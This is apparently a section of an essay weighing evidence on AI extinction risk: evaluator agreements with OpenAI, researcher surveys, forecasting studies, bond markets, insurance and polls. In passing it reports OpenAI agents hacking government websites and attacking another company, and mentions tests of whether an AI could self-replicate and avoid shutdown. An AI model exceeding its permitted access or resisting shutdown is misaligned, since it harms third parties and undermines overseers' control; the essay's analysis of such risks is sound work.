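OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators came on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. However, Transluce had recently revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites, so OpenAI didn't simply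 pick evaluators that would flatter it.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers can therefore tell whether Apollo didn't ask a question or OpenAI wouldn't answer it, and can treat a refusal as a reason for suspicion.

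These rights help only if staff feel able to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe the dismissed researchers may still say less to the next evaluator.

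A public body could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from developers' contributions, on the model of the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But evaluators have their own interests. Leicht points out that many depend on the same donors as the groups that lobby for compulsory testing, which would bring evaluators more work. He proposes separating the people who test models from those who argue for compulsory testing.

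Leicht also wants test results to lead to a clear recommendation, from the evaluators or someone else, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He argues that people are learning to ignore alarming results because the models go on sale anyway. Recommendations would create a record that others could compare with what happened after release. They would also test a voluntary system, because an evaluator that advised against a release might not be invited back.

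## What researchers, forecasters and investors expect

Company statements and test reports come from a few organisations with a lot to gain or lose. Combining the judgements of thousands of people should reduce the influence of any one interest. AI researchers know the technology, professional forecasters have practice at predicting, and investors lose money when they are wrong.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey, the one Alexander cited, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

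AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in a year, from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but concern may not have risen that much. The mean rose much less, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for the earlier survey. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more of them choose 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The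 share in the new survey is at the top of that range.

The median researcher's 10% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it should not be reported as the chance of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author accepts that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents wrote comments about disasters other than extinction.

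Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change the answers. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. The two dates should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks. In another study, from 2023, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual question.

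AI Impacts replies that this has been seen only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good reason to think most respondents who wrote 5% didn't mean a tiny number, but it doesn't show which way of asking is more accurate.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had ignored the survey. At least one sceptic did refuse to answer it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined because he thought many took the "AI-doomer" perspective.

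If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the field would be 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely to reply, it would be 26%. Even with a bias that strong, a large minority of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more.

AI Impacts took several precautions against such a bias. Its invitation in 2023 described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left in protest once they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts for AI safety produced the result. It can't rule out that people like Dietterich stayed away,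 however, because their answers are missing from both groups. (There is also a bias in the other direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to give higher probabilities.)

Self-selection can be much stronger than this. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The question's wording and date differed from the survey's, but people who attend such an event are surely more worried about extinction than most. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at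 about 50%. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews are evidence that some insiders hold such views, but not of how common those views are.

A larger survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how they asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts objects that the survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and that the team excluded about a fifth of completed responses. These are real weaknesses, though AI Impacts has an interest in defending its own method.

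The two results are compatible in any case, because an open question about the greatest worry measures what is on people's minds, while a question about probability measures how likely they think something is. Many drivers, asked what worries them most about their car, will mention the cost of repairs, although most would admit that a crash could kill them. AI Impacts' own respondents also worried more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

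Neither survey is recent enough to reflect the incidents of 2026. Cybernews, a news site, polled researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 8% found it not at all plausible. The poll had 103 respondents and produced no probabilities, so it can't show whether researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

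### Do company researchers worry more?

In 2023, AI Impacts compared researchers in companies with those in universities and found a median of at least 5% in both groups. This is evidence against the idea that worry about extinction comes mainly from company interests, since most academics don't profit from a company's warnings. But the evidence is limited. AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to survey. The industry group therefore includes many people whose employers have never warned about extinction.

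Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. They rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 in industry and 3.27 in universities, so if anything the people in industry were less worried. But with fewer than 20 respondents from industry, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. AI safety researchers averaged much lower, at 1.57, but people become safety researchers because they are worried.

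For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and academia. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the researchers at frontier developers that it would lead to explosive growth.

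Company researchers might expect faster growth because it would make their shares more valuable, because they see unreleased models, or because people who already expect it are more likely to join such companies. Academics may have their own reasons for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, attributes this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. An academic who fears looking foolish may therefore be as biased as an employee who owns shares. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing researchers' views before and after they change jobs might.

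### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field found that his respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own and that humans could always turn them off. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Those who saw AI as a tool also knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than ourselves, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

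Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments. If he is right, sceptical researchers' opinions deserve less weight, since many of them would be judging arguments they hadn't heard. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so concern could equally lead to familiarity with the arguments. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

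Field also tested whether reading the arguments changes people's minds, by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts. These included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed anyone's beliefs. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew more.

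The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and say that perhaps they are the ones who don't understand the subject. This inference has the same weakness as Field's, because people learn what their work requires. A safety researcher may not need to know about Markov random fields, one of the technical topics on the questionnaire.

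The two camps overlap more than the clusters suggest. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. If the same people responded to both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

### What an average needs

Averaging many opinions works well when people's mistakes are independent. Suppose one person's estimate is typically wrong by s, the correlation between any two people's errors is c, and n people give estimates. The average is then typically wrong by

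s × √(c + (1 − c) ÷ n)

If each person is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 1,580 people will typically be wrong by about a quarter of a point. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the average will typically be wrong by 5 points. An average of only 20 such people would be wrong by 5.4 points, so the other 1,560 would reduce the error by only about 0.4 points. Researchers who read the same papers, use the same models and follow the same online arguments are bound to share some errors, and a larger survey won't remove them.

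In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their answers converged on 10%. Kauk points out that the models probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls. Counting them as 241 further experts would largely mean counting those polls again.

Self-selection also produces a shared error. As Narayanan and Kapoor noted, people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, so even a survey that every AI researcher answered could be biased. Asking outsiders avoids this problem, but they know less about AI. The best remedy would be a track record on similar questions, which would show how far each group's answers need correcting.

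### Forecasters and the concerned

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied whether discussion could resolve the disagreement. It published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what would change their minds. It had 22 participants. The concerned participants were AI experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments.

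After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The two groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

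This is discouraging for anyone who hopes evidence will soon settle the matter. The groups disagreed much less about the distant future, though. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to be about how fast things will happen and how bad they will get, rather than whether powerful AI could ever be dangerous.

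Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of 1.7%. The choice of method matters more than most of the evidence the two groups discussed.

Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, also made predictions about the next few years, some of which can now be checked. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' probability was about 3.7 times the superforecasters' (8.6 ÷ 2.3), so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now be about 79% confident that the experts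 are the better guide.

However, it was a single event, and both groups thought it very unlikely. Across all the short-term questions, including those on other subjects, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate. It also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and their estimates of the chance of extinction. The results are a good reason to expect faster progress than either group did in 2022, and perhaps to raise somewhat any estimate of risk that depended on slow progress. They don't show that the experts' 3% for extinction is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

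People don't always underestimate AI, either. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the same 18 tasks in 2016 and 2023, and for 15 of them, the 2023 respondents expected machines to succeed later than the 2016 respondents had.

The institute now runs an ongoing panel that asks experts, superforecasters and the public for specific predictions and then checks them. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the median expert predicted generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. If the experts' predictions come true, we should trust company leaders' forecasts less, including the alarming ones.

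In the spring of 2026 the panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's summary, Bloomberg called the institute's work the best attempt it knew of, and concluded that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high. We can judge from the panel's short-term record whether its members understand AI progress, but not how well they predict such a catastrophe.

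Predictions about smaller disasters are easier to check. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how much harm various risks would do over five years. Each expert covered only the areas they said they knew. By the early 2030s we should know which experts were roughly right about misuse and accidents, and can use that to decide how much to trust their longer-term forecasts.

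### What interest rates would show

Surveys cost respondents nothing if they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore look at what people do with their savings. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone much richer, long-term interest rates would already be high. A simple version of their argument uses the equation

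r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn each year after inflation. Impatience, ρ, is the extra return people want for waiting a year even if they are certain to be alive and no richer. The variable h is the annual probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from another dollar.

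If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If people come to believe there is a 2% chance of extinction each year, the rate rises to 5%, because they see less point in saving for a future they may not live to see, so borrowers have to offer them more interest.

Chow and his co-authors use data from many countries to show that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when they first made the argument, in early 2023, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, within the next few decades.

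High rates would be harder to interpret. In the example, annual growth of 4% with no risk of extinction would also give a rate of 5%. Heavy government borrowing can raise rates as well. A rise in rates would therefore be weak evidence of danger, even if it was clearly due to AI.

Low rates are also consistent with a good deal of concern. An annual risk of 2% is very high, since it adds up to a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years. Even if investors agreed with the median researcher and treated the whole 10% as a risk of extinction, spreading it evenly over 75 years would give an annual risk of about 0.14% and an interest rate of 3.14% instead of 3%. That difference is too small to detect among everything else that affects rates. If investors expected the same 10% risk within the next decade, as Hubinger at Anthropic does, the annual risk would be about 1% and the ten-year rate would be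 about 4%. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't share Hubinger's view, but almost no evidence about whether they share the median researcher's.

Chow and his co-authors argue that people who expect to die soon can benefit now by saving less or borrowing more, and that interest rates rise if enough people do this. They are responding to the usual objection that market prices won't reflect the risk of extinction, because traders who correctly predict it won't be alive to collect and so have no reason to study the question.

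A trader can also make money before any catastrophe if other investors start to worry and interest rates rise. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 at an interest rate of 3% and $23 at 5%. Someone who borrows the bond, sells it for $41 and buys it back for $23 makes about $18.

This reply is good but incomplete, because the trader profits only if other investors change their minds in time. If they don't, he has taken an expensive risk for nothing. Few people who fear AI have enough savings to move the bond market by spending them, and those who are unsure may not want to spend money they will probably need in old age. Prices therefore reflect what wealthy savers and large funds believe, and it isn't clear that they have thought hard about extinction.

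Suppose the chance of low interest rates is 50% if a serious danger is near, because investors may have missed it, and 90% otherwise. Seeing low rates would then reduce the probability of a serious, near danger from 10% to about 6%. This makes low rates some evidence of safety, but how much depends almost entirely on how observant we think investors are. Their record with unprecedented dangers is short and mixed. In 2020, American share prices kept rising until 19 February, nearly four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan, but then fell sharply before most Americans had changed how they lived.

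### Bond yields and insurance

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines how American bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at its current price. If new models had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell and stayed lower for weeks, across ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and company bonds.

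Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as a sign that investors came to expect lower growth in consumption, or to think that an extreme outcome, good or bad, was less likely. In the equation above, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in r could come from an equal fall in h or, if γ is 1, in g, and we can't tell which from the yields.

Movements in yields around the releases also reflect only how investors' expectations changed. Yields could fall because a model was less impressive than investors expected, even if they still thought AI was dangerous. There were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news affected yields in the same weeks. The study is evidence against the view that each new model frightened bond investors, but it provides little evidence of how much risk they saw before or after a release.

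Insurers have a more direct reason to think about harm from AI, because they have to pay for it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. These requests do not necessarily mean that the insurers consider AI very dangerous.

An insurer may refuse a risk because many claims could arrive at once, even if the average loss is modest. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the actual cost will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer can safely charge a little more than the expected cost. But if all the customers use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, the insurer has a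 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, which could bankrupt it even though the expected cost is the same.

The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers see a risk of many simultaneous losses, or can't estimate the risk well enough to price it. The exclusions concern accidents and misuse. An insurer has no reason to exclude human extinction, since nobody would be left to file a claim. Separate cover for AI would provide better evidence, because the premiums would put a rough upper limit on the losses insurers expected, and anyone could compare them with later claims.

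## Public opinion as evidence

Most people don't work for an AI company or depend on a research grant, so their opinions about AI are less affected by conflicts of interest than experts' are. They also know much less about AI than experts do. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI, and 53% answered "just some" or "hardly anything".

Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

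Questions about speed and control draw larger majorities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Surveys abroad mostly measure general mood. Ipsos (2026) found that in 17 of 28 countries, people took a less favourable view of AI's benefits than a year earlier. In April, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. People can be afraid of AI without thinking it will kill everyone, so these answers are poor evidence of how many expect a catastrophe.

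AI experts are much more positive about AI than the public when both answer the same question. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 51% of the public were more concerned in August 2024 and 11% were more excited. Pew also asked about 1,000 American AI experts that year, of whom 15% were more concerned and 47% were more excited.

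This gap doesn't show that experts think extinction less likely. A researcher who expects AI to cure many diseases, but also sees a 10% chance that it ends humanity, might honestly answer "equally". The public also expects less of the technology. In the forecasting panel, members of the public predicted slower progress than the experts did.

### How the question shapes the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a policy group, asked 1,007 likely voters twice about banning local data centres, and published both results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, such as safety requirements and retraining for workers, 38% chose it. The ban was worded the same way both times. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report either that most voters chose a ban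 or that most did not.

The same poll found that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This is weaker support than it looks, because respondents didn't have to give anything up by agreeing, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. The group's summary should also be checked against its figures, because a heading in the report says that every oversight measure tested got at least 65% support among Republicans, while the figures include 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies.

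Mentioning AI in a survey question can change the answer. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". In April 2023, 12% named AI or something similar, such as robots. The next month, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. A threat to civilisation is milder than extinction, and the samples were different, but many of the 61% probably had not been thinking about AI until someone asked.

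AI also ranks low when voters compare it with everyday problems. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. About 2% did both, so most of the voters who prioritized AI must have been concerned about something other than extinction, such as unemployment. Before the November midterm elections, 44% of voters considered AI very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%.

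Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Some voters may also think their representative can do something about petrol prices but not about extinction. Or many people who call extinction "likely" may not mean what a forecaster would. The poll results fit any of these explanations, so the 27% should not be read as a considered estimate of the danger.

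### When a crowd can judge a danger

People treat public opinion as evidence of three things: how likely a catastrophe is, how much risk people will accept, and what governments can do. The best argument for using it to judge how likely a catastrophe is comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. In a large group, the majority is almost certain to be right.

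If each person is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 people will be right 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 people 99.9% of the time. A majority of three experts who are each right 80% of the time will be right 90% of the time. A thousand people who know very little can therefore be more accurate than a few experts. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of 101 will be right 16% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 0.1% of the time.

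It is reasonable to put the public's chance of being right above 50% on matters that people see for themselves. About half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and they can notice bad answers. Workers can notice when software takes over their colleagues' tasks. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Some of that increase may reflect what they saw at work. Nobody has comparable experience of extinction, so we cannot tell whether the public's chance of being right about it is above or below 50%.

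The theorem also requires a definite question. In 2023 a majority said that AI could threaten civilisation, and in 2026 a majority did not see a high risk of extinction. Even if both majorities were certainly right, people who put the risk at 1% could still disagree with people who put it at 10%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because people get their information from the same places. Suppose 20% of people repeat whatever the news reports, and the other 80% judge for themselves and are right 55% of the time. Then 64% of people are right when the news is right, but only 44% (0.80 × 0.55) when it is wrong. In a large crowd, the majority is therefore right almost exactly as often as the news is, so a poll adds nothing to reading the news.

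Much of what people hear about AI risk comes from a few sources. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Counting both the companies' warnings and the public's worry as evidence therefore partly counts the warnings twice. The audience at the Harvard event is an extreme case, because everyone had just heard the same arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 attendees after the talk and discussion, but their answers are not 89 separate assessments of the danger.

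Party loyalty seems to be another shared influence. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Democrats and Republicans lived through the same advances in AI, so the facts alone can hardly explain why their views moved in opposite directions.

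### How much risk people will accept

Even if the public can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it may have a good claim to decide which probabilities are tolerable. In the formula for when a government should act, p is a question for experts, but the losses A and W depend partly on what people value. Risk researchers have long disagreed about whether public fears express such values or are mistakes.

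The psychologist Paul Slovic defended the public in a 1987 article, *Perception of Risk*. He described studies in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Ordinary people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk included more. They gave high ratings to hazards they dreaded as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfair in whom they harmed, and to hazards that were new, invisible or poorly understood. Slovic thought these were legitimate concerns that experts' assessments tended to omit.

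The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's work in 2002, thought much of the disagreement came from errors. People judge a danger by how easily they can picture it and neglect how likely it is. In an experiment he cites, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. People also tend to think that a technology they consider risky has few benefits, which suggests they rely on a general feeling instead of weighing the risks against the benefits.

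Opinion about AI shows signs of this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Someone could hold these views consistently, since a very capable AI might both replace workers and escape control. But such an AI should also be better at medical research, so someone who expects one should be more hopeful about that, not less.

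Slovic and Sunstein can both be right, because people can reasonably dread an outcome and still misjudge its probability. A danger that kills 1,000 people every year has the same expected death toll as one with a 1-in-8-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion of us. Someone who would pay more to prevent the second danger isn't necessarily making a mistake, since extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. But someone who would pay the same amount to prevent it whether the chance was 1 in 8 million or 1 in 8 is ignoring the probability.

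Polls on AI rarely give respondents a probability or ask them to make a trade-off, so they can't show how much of the public's caution is of each kind. When the Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the reverse. Yet CBS News found that most Americans thought the US had to develop AI faster than China. People may want both. If a government can't deliver both, it can't learn from these answers how much risk people would accept to stay ahead.

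Some experts share the public's caution. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. This question is better than most because respondents had to consider the risk together with the reason for taking it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, so the choice of respondents and questions deserves some scrutiny.

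### Worry before and after the incidents of 2026

Timur Kuran and Sunstein described in 1999 how a fear can spread because other people voice it. They called this an availability cascade. Some people assume the fear has some basis because they hear others express it, while others repeat it because they don't want to seem callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to picture and therefore more believable. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged that activists who start cascades sometimes do good, but they wanted officials to have more protection from sudden public demands.

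Suppose people start out undecided about a danger, and each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. They speak in turn. If the first two both voice fear, the third will join them even if her own impression is reassuring, because their two impressions outweigh her one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A million people may end up voicing the fear, but only the first two have revealed anything about their own impressions. Each of those two impressions has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60% to 40%), for a combined ratio of 2.25, which raises the probability of danger from 50% to 69%. Reassurance can spread in the same way, so public calm can be equally weak evidence.

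In 2026, many people were already worried about AI before the summer's incidents. An NBC News poll in late February and early March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). In June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, 52% of respondents told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Most of the rise in Pew's figure had come much earlier, just after ChatGPT appeared, when it went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023.

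In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only slightly after the incidents, from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the two samples were about the same size, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight.

Unprompted mentions of extinction changed more. The share of people who named AI in answer to the Existential Risk Observatory's question rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in its latest survey, which followed the summer's incidents. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey used only about 300 people from an online platform, and its author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. He suspects the incidents and the media attention contributed to the rise. The public's general unease therefore seems to have come before the news in 2026, and its attention to extinction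 after it.

A rise in worry after a publicised incident adds almost no evidence of danger beyond the incident itself. Once we know what happened at Hugging Face, for example, the fear of people who read about it would be further evidence only if they knew something that the reports left out.

Public alarm can be reasonable even when an incident does little damage. Slovic pointed out that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused few if any deaths but great alarm, because people took it as a sign that the experts didn't fully understand the technology. OpenAI's failure to notice for days that its own agents had attacked another company may be a similar sign. That is a reason to find out what went wrong, which polls can't help with.

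Concern can also fade without anyone showing that a danger has passed. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans named terrorism as their top concern in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, compared with less than 1% in August 2026. These figures show how much attention people were paying to terrorism, not how probable an attack was.

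### What voters make possible

When a politician judges whether a law can pass, voters' attention to the issue matters a great deal, because a politician can safely ignore a view that doesn't affect votes. In an ABC News and Washington Post poll, two thirds of Americans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. But in April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among the three most important issues for voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

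The staff may have underestimated the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in November, though not the most important one. Earlier CBS polling had linked opposition to local data centres with worries about the environment and resources. A government might therefore find it easier to block a data centre than to require safety tests, even if the tests would do more to prevent a loss of control over AI.

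This fits an argument made a year earlier in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Two of the paper's four authors work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people. Showing that a message mobilises people also doesn't show that it is true.

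Public opinion can change the probability of a catastrophe by changing what governments do. Suppose the probability is 10% without strict rules and 5% with them, and there is a 20% chance that governments will adopt them. The overall probability is then 9%. If public worry doubles the chance of strict rules to 40%, the overall probability falls to 8%. A forecaster who trusts the rules to work should therefore become slightly less worried when a poll shows that voters have become more worried. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would probably increase the danger, the same poll should make the forecaster more worried.

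## Common sense and past false alarms

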